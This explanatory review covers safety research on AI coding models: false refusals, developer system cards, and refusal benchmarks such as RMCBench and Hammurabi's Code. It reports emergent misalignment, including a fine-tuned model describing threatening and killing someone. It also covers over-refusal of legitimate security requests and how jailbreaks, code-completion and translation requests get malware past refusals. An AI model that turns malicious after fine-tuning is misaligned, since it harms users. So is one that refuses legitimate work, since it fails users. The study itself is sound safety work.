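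Liu and colleagues used four tests to check PurpCode-32B for false refusals. On 750 legitimate CyberSecEval prompts that resemble requests for attack tools, it answered 92.7%, behind Sonnet 4 (96.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (94.0%) but well ahead of Qwen3-32B (77.5%). They built another test, XSCode, because the existing prompts were wordy and concentrated on attacks. It contains 589 short, harmless programming requests that mention security terms, picked by six graduate students from more than 3,000 candidates. PurpCode-32B scored 93.5% and the next best models 87.6%. XSCode also counts insecure code as a failure, so part of that lead may come from more secure code. PurpCode-32B also did best on two general tests of false refusal, answering at least 98% of the prompts.

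Results for SafeCoder, an earlier method for training models to write secure code, show why a security score can mislead unless the model is also tested on legitimate requests. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with SafeCoder produced secure code on 97.9% of the prompts in one benchmark, but it answered only 26.3% of the legitimate CyberSecEval prompts.

### What developers report about their coding models

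OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1, the version of o3 that powered Codex at its release. OpenAI had already trained o3 to reason over its safety policies through deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI, its existing training for chat carried over to related coding tasks, so the model would refuse to build a website for selling illegal drugs. OpenAI didn't consider this enough for malware, so it wrote a more detailed malware policy and created separate training data for it.

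OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse some high-risk requests, give only background or defensive content for others, and handle dual-use requests without refusing or hedging too much. A synthetic data pipeline generated malware-related prompts, code snippets and configurations of the agent's working environment for this training.

OpenAI reports that codex-1 refused 97% and 98% of the prompts in two internal malware tests. The first test included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, where refusing isn't always right, but OpenAI doesn't report a false refusal rate. It also doesn't disclose how many training examples it used or exactly what it rewarded. OpenAI's report doesn't mention copyright or discriminatory code. In September 2025, OpenAI described the same malware policy and data for the next model, GPT-5-Codex.

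By December 2025, the emphasis had moved towards safe completions. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.2-Codex to be as helpful as possible on cybersecurity education while refusing or de-escalating requests for operational help with abuse, such as creating malware or stealing credentials. On prompts outside the training set, the model followed the policy slightly less well than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI reports that this training also made the model a little less helpful on high-risk dual-use requests. The addendum mentions licences only in a warning that an agent with internet access might use code with licence restrictions.

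Makers of open-weight models may publish even less. Liu and colleagues found no documentation of safety training for the Qwen3 models or DeepSeek-R1. The models may have had such training anyway, and Qwen3-32B gave safe responses in 93.9% of the attack teams' conversations. But a company adapting such a model to its own code has no description of the behaviour it should try to preserve.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

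A company might fine-tune a model on its own repositories to teach it the company's coding style. The new examples all pair requests with helpful code, so none of them rewards refusing. This training can weaken the model's refusals even when every example is harmless, because it changes the same parameters that produce refusals.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an earlier finding that benign fine-tuning alone raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in ordinary dense models. They also observed some deterioration after training models on secure code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models were more harmful than their originals, which fits this pattern, although deliberate design choices could also explain the difference.

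The results for codex-1 may show the same thing on a small scale. OpenAI made codex-1 by training o3 further on software engineering. On a standard refusal test, it scored one to four percentage points lower than o3 in six of the thirteen categories, including hate and personal data. It scored the same in the other seven, including the two for illicit behaviour, which are the closest to malware. The losses are small, and OpenAI doesn't intend codex-1 for general chat.

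### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on code can make a model behave maliciously in other areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response containing a security vulnerability. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the responses didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

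The headline rate of misaligned answers was about 20%, but it came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate was 6% on the 48 preregistered questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code-specialised model. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and apparently neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggested that the model was responding to the deception and not just the flaws in the code.

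These experiments mostly measure harmful output that the prompt didn't ask for, not compliance with harmful requests, so a test that only counts refused malware requests would miss it. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's prompts asks the model to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then killing them.

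Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that the training teaches the model to write flawed functions and also makes it act like the sort of character who would sabotage a user.

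In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the training documents most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument, that general misalignment is a more stable solution for a model to learn than misalignment restricted to the task. If that is right, a model can become malicious outside code without many examples of malice outside code.

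Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance than from insecure code. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data led to misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated prompts.

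Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained twelve open-weight models on both secure and insecure code and counted only the difference between the two. Of the twelve, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of their runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters, which is consistent with a link between the effect and model size. However, the effect was originally also reported in the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it would be unwise to assume that smaller code models are immune.

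Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Early stopping needs no special tools, but the developer has to measure misalignment during training, and so must already suspect a problem.

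Repairing a misaligned model also seemed easy at first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 200 benign examples and eliminated the misalignment measured by their test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers again when prompts contained cues related to code.

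Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar result. When 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3% when a system prompt told the models to put their answers in a Python string. Some misalignment remained under that prompt even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples, which had seemed harmless in the original study, became misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes.

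This is a particular problem for code models because requests to format an answer as Python are unusual in general chat but routine for a coding assistant. A developer who fine-tunes such a model and then tests it only on ordinary conversation could miss the misalignment that appears when people use it for coding.

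## Measuring refusals

A refusal rate depends on which requests researchers send, how they sort responses, and who or what does the sorting. *Code Red!* is useful for seeing how much these choices matter because Al-Kaswan and colleagues explain most of theirs, and their prompt set, Hammurabi's Code, covers malware, copyright and bias together. The models they tested are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but anyone measuring refusals today still has to make the same choices.

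### Choosing the prompts

Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand. They took a kind of harm from the literature, wrote a prompt about it, tried it on a model and varied the wording. If a response pointed to a related kind of harm, they added that too. They ended up with 509 prompts in 26 subcategories. Eleven subcategories, such as key generators and copyleft licences, concern copyright, and another eleven concern malware. The other four form a category called "unfair/dangerous", which groups biased code with phishing, cyberattacks and attacks on machine-learning models.

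The unfair/dangerous category has 189 prompts, copyright has 165 and malware has 155. An average over all the prompts therefore gives the most weight to unfair/dangerous, which has the fewest subcategories. Only one of its four subcategories is about bias, so the category's average is also a poor measure of bias.

Hammurabi's Code contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every message would get a perfect score. The prompts have also been public since February 2025, when Al-Kaswan and colleagues put a replication package online. Other researchers can use it to check the work, but developers can also train on the prompts, and a newer model's high score might partly reflect that training.

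Young and Moody reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts each and not including Hammurabi's Code. Most consist of single messages that describe the program in words. A few supply code to complete or put the request to a coding agent, and only one spreads a malicious task over several messages. The harmful aim is explicit in some sets and disguised in others.

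The number of prompts in a set is a poor guide to how many different requests it covers. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts are 320 requests, each rewritten in eleven ways. CySecBench, the largest set, started from 657 terms that one model listed and another turned into prompts. A model that refuses one version of a request may well refuse the others, so thousands of related prompts can provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Young and Moody also found little coverage of some attacks that matter a lot in practice, such as supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component that other people's software depends on.

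For these reasons, Young and Moody did not pool the refusal rates from the thirteen sets. They argue that an 80% refusal rate on MalwareBench and an 80% refusal rate on CySecBench do not necessarily measure the same behavior. A claim that a model "refuses 80% of malicious-code requests" calls for the same caution if it does not specify the requests.

### Separating code from knowledge

Some prompts ask for a program and others ask for an explanation. Young and Moody report that code models refuse requests for programs 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often than requests for explanations. If so, a model's score can depend heavily on how many of each the prompt set contains.

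Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, tried to solve this by sorting existing prompts into the two kinds. They took 3,133 prompts from four public sets and had five language models judge whether each one called for working software or for information. A prompt received a label if at least three models agreed. The resulting bank has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a second release, which extended the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight sets, with 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge.

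In the second bank, the mix of requests for code and requests for knowledge varies widely between prompt sets. All 320 of the bank's MalwareBench prompts are requests for code. Of the 520 prompts from AdvBench, a general set from 2023 that also covers weapons and disinformation, only 123 are requests for code and 393 are requests for knowledge. The judges couldn't settle the other four. A model that refuses 98% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code would refuse 50% of the MalwareBench prompts and about 87% of the AdvBench ones. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the model was much safer on AdvBench, even though its refusal rate for each kind of request was the same.

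Neither prompt-bank paper tests how models respond, so the estimated size of the gap still depends on Young and Moody's unpublished study. If other researchers found a much smaller gap, mixing the two kinds of prompt would distort the scores less. A working keylogger would still be more immediately dangerous than a description of one, which is a reason to report scores for the two kinds separately.

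A prompt labelled "request for code" is also not necessarily one that a model should refuse. About a fifth of the second bank's requests for code (971) come from Scam2Prompt, the set of innocent-looking developer requests that led models to produce code containing scam addresses. A good model would fulfil these requests without the scam address, which would lower its refusal rate on the bank. Anyone measuring refusals with the bank should probably remove these prompts or score them separately.

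### Human labels and kappa

Al-Kaswan and colleagues classified the models' responses using the four labels described earlier: refusal, harmless answer, answer with a warning, and full answer. They sampled 1,000 responses, balanced across models and subcategories. Three authors labelled the sample independently after agreeing on definitions and examples. They never chose three different labels for the same response, so the final label was always the one that at least two of them had chosen.

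To measure how well the labellers agreed, they used kappa. Simple percentages can mislead because two people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 responses as harmful or harmless, each calls half of them harmful, and they agree on 90. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. If each instead calls only 10 of the 100 harmful and they again agree on 90, chance would give 82% agreement, because both say "harmless" most of the time, and kappa falls to about 0.44. The second result deserves less confidence, since the two agreed on only five of the 15 responses that either called harmful.

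Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure it across a larger group. Agreement in *Code Red!* was very high, with pairwise kappas of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.95 and an alpha of 0.95 for the group.

They are also weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement more the further apart the two labels are. Al-Kaswan and colleagues numbered the labels from 1 for a refusal to 4 for a full answer, so confusing a refusal with a harmless answer is one step, and confusing it with a full answer is three. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, either because the line between refusals and harmless answers is blurry or because a labeller had overlooked a brief warning in a long response. Neither kind changes whether the response counts as harmful, so a small penalty makes sense. However, confusing a harmless answer with an answer that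 carries a warning is also only one step, even though it does change whether the response counts as harmful.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. The three labellers had settled the definitions among themselves, including the contested decision to count an answer with a warning as harmful. Labellers with a different view of warnings could agree with each other just as well and get very different rates.

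Even so, *Code Red!* is more careful than most work in this area. Young and Moody found that none of their thirteen prompt sets came with a Fleiss' kappa, or any similar measure of agreement between independent labellers, for the refusal labels. In some cases a set's authors labelled everything themselves. In others the labels came from an automated check, such as a list of known malicious addresses, or from where the researchers had found the code.

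The finding is a little too harsh. An automated check of whether a web address is on a blocklist doesn't need a panel of human labellers the way judging a refusal does. Two of the sets also involved some comparison with people. JailbreakBench includes 300 examples of human preferences for calibrating a judge model, and MalwareBench compared its judge models with expert labels on 300 responses.

### When kappa breaks down

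Young and Moody recommend Fleiss' kappa as a standard, but their second prompt bank shows that it can't be the only standard. The table covers five of the eight sets in that bank. The agreement column gives the average share of judge pairs that chose the same label. The judges were labeling prompts as code or knowledge, so their agreement is not evidence of how reliably anyone labels refusals.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Requests for code | Agreement between judges | Fleiss' kappa |
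|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 98.9% | −0.006 |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 702 | 83.9% | 0.664 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 96.3% | 0.910 |

The judges agreed almost perfectly on MalwareBench, yet kappa was slightly below zero. Nearly every label was "code", so chance agreement was also close to 100%, which left almost no room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1990. Young and Moody propose reporting plain agreement alongside kappa, or instead of it, whenever more than 95% of the labels in a set are the same.

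Refusal labels are likely to run into the same problem. If a recent model refuses 98% of a set of malware requests, two labellers could agree on nearly every response and still get a low kappa because of a few disputed cases. Those cases matter most because they determine whether the harmful compliance rate is 1% or 3%. Publishing the disputed responses, or at least describing them, would be more informative than either the agreement rate or kappa.

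### Automatic labellers and judge models

Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained an automatic labeller because they had too many responses to label by hand. Three people can label 1,000 responses, but 70 models answering 509 prompts once each would produce more than 35,000, and the study sampled repeatedly. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns from the human labels which numbers go with which label. They trained the classifier on half of the 1,000 labelled responses, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with four different splits.

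Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained several classifiers to label refusals automatically. The average kappa between the classifiers and the human labels was about 0.82, below the 0.91 or more between the human labellers. They used the classifier with the highest kappa, 0.854, but choosing the best of several by their test results tends to overstate its performance, so the average is the safer estimate. They report a single figure for the whole set, so it is unclear whether the classifier was less accurate on, for example, copyright than on malware.

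An earlier method used a language model as a judge, giving it the response and a description of the four labels. Larger models did this better but cost more, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 family, refused to label responses that contained illicit material, even when told to return only a label in a fixed format. The embedding method was cheaper and at least as accurate.

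Judge models have since become the usual choice, with mixed results. According to Young and Moody, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on about 80% of the 300 MalwareBench responses, and GPT-4o-mini on only 67%. The rating scale had four levels, from irrelevant output to complete malicious code. With only two levels, agreement rose to about 90%, so many of the errors concerned how good the malicious code was.

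Even a small error rate in the judge can distort the results for a model that rarely complies. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of harmful responses as harmless and 5% of harmless ones as harmful. A model with a true harmful compliance rate of 40% would appear to comply 41% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 2% would appear to comply 6.8% of the time, more than three times the true rate. Judges that were accurate enough to compare the models of 2023 may therefore be unable to tell two well-trained recent models apart.

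How much to worry about judge models depends on how well human raters do. In their review, Young and Moody cite as a warning a study in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. In the paper on their first prompt bank, they cite the same study more favourably, because the median human annotator reached only 0.51. Both readings are fair, because the judge was about as good as a typical person, but people disagreed a lot about what was safe.

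One remedy is to use several judges from different companies and take the majority label, as Young and Moody did for both prompt banks. In the second bank, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super labelled 61% of the prompts as requests for code, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next labelled 74% that way. Dropping Nemotron would have raised kappa from 0.767 with five judges to 0.832 with four. Young and Moody kept it, arguing that its differing labels pointed to prompts that really were ambiguous. That seems right, and the example also shows that a researcher could raise kappa simply by dropping the judge that disagrees with the others.

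The two panels agreed on 94% of the prompts they shared. Young and Moody claim that the panels had no judge in common, and conclude that the labels must reflect a real distinction. But Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, and a Zhipu AI model on the second was a newer version of one on the first. The agreement is still impressive, though less independent than they claim. The two papers also report different results for the first panel. The first paper says that every prompt reached a majority, while the second counts 98 that did not. Young and Moody have not yet checked the labels in the second bank against human ones.

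Missing labels from judge models are also still a problem. One of the five judges, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, returned no label for 123 prompts. Young and Moody attribute this to a content filter at the company that hosted the model, because the same prompts failed every time and harmless ones went through. Of the 123 prompts, 115 came from AdvBench, more than a fifth of that set. A researcher who used only this judge and dropped the unlabeled prompts would have lost many of the most openly harmful ones, with no obvious sign of a problem.

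### What 70 older models did

Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose 70 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They left out any that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which excluded the most expensive models of the time. Anthropic's entries, for example, were Claude Instant and the small Claude 3 Haiku. Some models appeared in several versions, including five of GPT-3.5. The list also included Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier that isn't meant to answer requests.

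The 70 models varied widely. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave the fewest full answers, but they rarely refused and usually offered a harmless answer instead. A version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave the most full answers, so a model's maker was a poor guide to its behaviour. The three code-specialised models ranked 20th, 49th and 62nd, which suggests no advantage over general-purpose ones, though three models are too few to settle the matter.

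Al-Kaswan and colleagues argue that an answer with a warning is still harmful, but they ranked the models only by how often they answered without one. A model that wrote ransomware on every request and always added a sentence of disapproval would rank first. This flaw may explain an odd result for Dolphin, a family of models fine-tuned on data without refusals. Two Dolphin models ranked 53rd and 57th, as expected, but a third, built on Llama 3, ranked 8th, while Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B ranked 30th. The third Dolphin model might have kept some of the original model's caution, or it might have given many warnings.

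Most of the fine-tuned models, including those in the Hermes, OpenHermes and Dolphin families, were more harmful than their originals. Perplexity's versions of Llama, which had a different purpose, behaved much like the originals. Even the models trained without refusals sometimes gave warnings or harmless answers. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that some earlier safety training survived, or that the makers had not removed every refusal from the new data.

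Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers. The number of parameters had a correlation of −0.27 with a model's share of full answers and 0.21 with its share of refusals. Size therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in full answers between models. At most about 55 of the 70 models had a published size, so the −0.27 correlation is only borderline statistically significant. Size had almost no correlation with harmless answers (−0.01), although Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more helpful. They also point out that companies that can afford to train very large models can afford more safety training, so size itself may not be what reduces harmful answers.

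Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each word, made little difference. One example is temperature, which makes output more random as it rises. To imitate a malicious user, Al-Kaswan and colleagues used an optimisation program to adjust four settings on ten models and look for the most harmful output. After ten rounds, the output was only marginally more harmful or no worse. Ten rounds is a short search over four settings, but the result suggests that refusal rates measured at default settings aren't badly wrong for other settings.

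A persistent user can get past refusals more easily by asking again. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Attempts are probably not fully independent, since some prompts nearly always work and others never do. Still, someone who needs only one copy of a program cares about the best of several responses, which an average doesn't measure. A study that samples repeatedly could report both the average compliance rate and the chance that the model complies at least once.

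### Copyright and malware compared

Models handled copyright prompts better than malware prompts. On copyright prompts, harmless answers were the most common response and refusals were relatively uncommon. On malware prompts, refusals and warnings together made up most responses. On unfair/dangerous prompts, harmless answers were somewhat more common than the other three kinds of response, which were about equally frequent.

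Whether the models did better on copyright or malware depends on the scoring. If refusing is the ideal response, they did better on malware. The headline result depends on treating a harmless answer as at least as good as a refusal and an answer with a warning as a failure.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues present the category results in charts and descriptions, without exact percentages, so the headline can be tested only roughly. On malware, they describe eight of the eleven subcategories as having a 10% to 20% chance of an answer. They put remote access tools close to 50%, and botnets and phishing also above the rest. That suggests full answers to about a fifth of the malware prompts. On copyright, they say almost half the responses were harmless answers, although the scale of their chart suggests a figure nearer 40%. If 40% were harmless answers and 15% were refusals, the remaining 45% were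 answers with or without warnings. If those were split evenly, full answers would make up slightly more than a fifth of the responses.

On this estimate, models gave full answers about equally often to copyright and malware prompts, and the ranking doesn't clearly hold if warnings aren't counted as harmful. Copyright's advantage seems to come largely from the many warnings on malware prompts. This makes the headline result less reliable, because the case for counting warnings as harmful is weaker for copyright than for malware.

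Results varied more within each category than between categories. Models gave full answers to nearly half of the prompts about watermarking, remote access tools and attacks on machine-learning models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that remote access tools have so many legitimate uses that models missed the illicit purpose in the prompt, and that attacks on machine-learning models were too new for the training to cover. They offer no explanation for the watermarking result. Prompts about code-sharing platforms also drew many harmful responses, while those about copy protection, copyleft licences and key generators mostly drew harmless answers. The average for copyright therefore greatly understates how often models help to strip watermarks.

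The results for bias are the hardest to interpret. Bias is a single subcategory, and part of its result reflects OpenAI's filter rather than its models. More importantly, every prompt asked for something harmful, so the prompt set can't measure how often a model adds a discriminatory line that nobody requested.

### Willingness and working harm

*Code Red!* gives the same score to a model that produces broken ransomware as to one that produces working ransomware. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did this to measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not how well it programs. This is reasonable because a weak model that tries to write ransomware and fails has the same gap in its training as a strong one that succeeds, and the gap becomes dangerous once the developer applies the same training to a more capable model.

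But willingness is a poor measure of the harm a model can do now. To measure that harm, researchers have to run the code. RedCode, which Guo and colleagues released in 2024, does this for coding agents. According to Young and Moody, the first of its two parts has 4,050 test cases that ask an agent to do something risky, described either in words or as code. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment that the researchers can inspect and throw away. Scripts then check what happened in the container instead of relying on the agent's closing message, so the researchers can distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and failed.

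The second part has 160 prompts across eight families of malware. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The researchers send the resulting code to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.

Guo and colleagues tested 19 models in three agent frameworks. The agents rejected risky operations on the operating system more readily than technically flawed code. They were also less likely to reject a risky instruction when it was written in ordinary language than when it was written as code. In RMCBench, a malware test without agents, models instead refused far less often when the prompt contained code. The two tests give models different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to generalise about whether harmful requests get past models more easily as code or as prose.

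More capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore pose quite different risks, and a more capable model could be more dangerous even if it refuses slightly more often.

JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, records whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code was free of syntax errors, and whether it ran. When the agents started with an empty project, they accepted 61% of the malicious requests on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. The failure rate therefore depends on whether a test measures willingness to comply or working malicious code.

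Running the code has its own limits. Antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that resembles known malware, so VirusTotal might not flag a novel malicious program. Code that crashes in the container might work on another machine, or after a small correction that even a novice could make. A program can also run without errors and still not do what an attacker needs. These tests take much more effort than reading responses, which is probably one reason only a few of the thirteen sets involve running code. Willingness to comply is probably a more useful measure than whether the code works for a developer deciding how to train a model, but both matter when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

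### False refusals and base rates

None of these measures shows how often a model refuses legitimate requests. To measure that, researchers need a second set of prompts that are harmless but look suspicious, such as the legitimate CyberSecEval prompts that Liu and colleagues used for PurpCode. Even with both rates, readers can easily misjudge how a model's refusals affect users in practice, because malicious requests are presumably a small share of what people ask.

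In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant receives 1,000 requests, 10 of which are malicious. It refuses 97% of the malicious requests and 7% of the others.

| | Requests | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 69.3 | 920.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 79.0 | 921.0 |

Of the 79 refusals, about 88% (69.3) were of legitimate requests. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model stops 97% of malicious requests, even though most of the requests it refuses are legitimate. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, legitimate requests would make up almost 99% of refusals.

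Raising the 97% would hardly help. If the model refused all 10 malicious requests, about 87% of its refusals would still be mistakes. Cutting the false refusal rate from 7% to 1% would lower that share to about 50%. When malicious requests are rare, the false refusal rate largely determines how many refusals are mistakes.

Each rate in the example is realistic on its own. OpenAI reported 97% for codex-1 on one of its malware tests, and PurpCode-32B failed to answer about 7% of the legitimate CyberSecEval prompts. But combining the two rates this way is too pessimistic, because those legitimate prompts resemble requests for attack tools and most programming requests don't. A model that declines 7% of the legitimate CyberSecEval prompts will decline far fewer requests to sort a list or fix a button.

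A more realistic version might have 50 legitimate requests that touch on security and 940 that don't. If the model refuses 7% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, it makes about 4.4 false refusals alongside the 9.7 correct ones, and the share of refusals that are false falls to 31%. People who work in security make up 5% of the legitimate users in this example but receive nearly 80% of the false refusals.

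The answer therefore depends heavily on who uses the product. At a company that sells tools for testing network defences, almost every request might look suspicious and almost none be malicious, so the first calculation could be close to the truth. On an anonymous public service, the share of malicious requests might be much higher. A developer can estimate these shares from its own traffic, for instance by having people read a random sample of requests. Outside researchers usually can't, so published tests report the two rates separately and seldom estimate how many of a product's refusals are mistakes.

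## Malware requests

Code models were poor at refusing malware requests in 2024. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RMCBench*, sent 473 malicious-code requests to 11 models, which refused only 28.71% of them. The models refused 40.36% of text-to-code requests, which describe the wanted program in words, but only 11.52% of code-to-code requests, which supply malicious code for the model to complete or translate. Developers have long since replaced those models, so this difference is now more useful than the overall rate.

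### What the models of 2024 refused

To base their requests on real malware, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for popular projects that mentioned malware or malicious code, and found 392. GPT-3.5 summarised what the programs did, and two of the researchers checked and edited the summaries. These became 182 text-to-code requests, of which 80 contained an openly malicious word such as "virus" and 102 described the program's behaviour without one. Another 100 requests added a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model break its rules. The 191 code-to-code requests consisted of 100 programs to complete and 91 to translate into another programming language.

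The table gives the percentage of requests that each of seven models refused, along with the average for all 11 models. The last column also includes the jailbreaks.

| Model | Malicious word used | No malicious word | Code completion | Code translation | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 88.75 | 69.61 | 28.00 | 9.89 | 48.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 81.25 | 44.12 | 14.00 | 9.89 | 44.19 |
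| Llama 3 8B | 76.25 | 28.43 | 35.00 | 13.19 | 43.55 |
| GPT-4 | 75.00 | 35.29 | 13.00 | 4.40 | 35.73 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.75 | 18.63 | 7.00 | 1.10 | 30.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.00 | 22.55 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 18.39 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 6.25 | 3.92 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.96 |
| Average of all 11 | 60.80 | 28.43 | 15.36 | 7.29 | 28.71 |

Most of these models would have looked fairly safe if tested only on requests with openly malicious wording. CodeLlama refused nearly four in five of these requests, slightly more than GPT-4 did, but translated almost every malicious program it was given.

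Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing a malicious word with a description makes a request harder to refuse. That is probably true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect. They sorted the 182 requests by whether they contained a malicious word, so the two groups describe different programs. Some of the requests without such a word might have been for less harmful programs. A better test would compare two versions of each request, one with the malicious word and one with a description in its place.

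Disguising a request generally lowers the refusal rate, but an obvious disguise can raise it. Five of the 11 models refused less often when a request came with a jailbreak than when it only lacked a malicious word, and six refused more often. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4%, while Llama 3's rose from 28.43% to 69%. Chen and colleagues note that most of these jailbreaks were written for GPT-3.5. The texts were also public, so some of the other models might have learned to treat them as a sign of a harmful request.

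GPT-4 labelled all 5,203 responses, including its own. Two of the researchers checked its labels by labelling a sample of 269 responses themselves. They report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but GPT-4's labels matched theirs for only 237 responses (88%). Most of the errors were among the 38 responses that the researchers judged unclear, usually because they were garbled or contained only a meaningless fragment of malicious code. GPT-4 labelled 27 of these harmful. As a result, the rate of harmful compliance in the sample was 72% by GPT-4's labels and 64% by the researchers' labels.

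The refusal rates are much more reliable, since GPT-4 counted 65 refusals in the sample and the researchers counted 60. For text-to-code requests, the rates also include harmless answers. Nobody ran the code, so the rates don't show that the models supplied usable malware in the other 71% of cases.

### Why models missed malicious code

Chen and colleagues suggest that code is more abstract than prose, so models focus more on understanding it and less on whether to help. They also observe that the datasets developers used to teach models human values contained almost no malicious code. If the difficulty of understanding code is the cause, more capable models should get better at refusing without any special effort. If the training data is the cause, even a very capable model could still translate malware, because it was never trained to recognize that a translation request can be harmful.

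The results by programming language fit either explanation. Among the code-to-code requests, models refused most often when the malware was in Python (15.82%), rarely when it was in Go (4.33%), and never when it was in Bash, a language for operating a computer from the command line. Chen and colleagues think this is because models were trained on more Python and understand it better.

They also argue that long inputs distract models, but their evidence seems to rest on a mistake. For code completion, what they present as refusal rates fall steadily from 65.68% for prompts of up to 500 tokens to 0% for prompts over 2,500. However, the figures for the six length bands add up to 100%, so they appear to be each band's share of all refusals. If most prompts were short, most refusals would be of short prompts even if length had no effect. The translation data even suggest the opposite of their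 claim. Prompts of 1,500 to 2,500 tokens made up about 17% of translation requests but about 32% of refusals, which suggests that models refused them nearly twice as often as average.

Openly malicious words may also explain part of the gap in refusal rates between text-to-code and code-to-code requests. In a code-to-code request, the instruction is innocent ("translate this program"), and the model has to find the harm in the code. The fairest comparison is therefore with text-to-code requests that lack a malicious word. Models refused 28.43% of those, which reduces the gap from 29 percentage points to 17.

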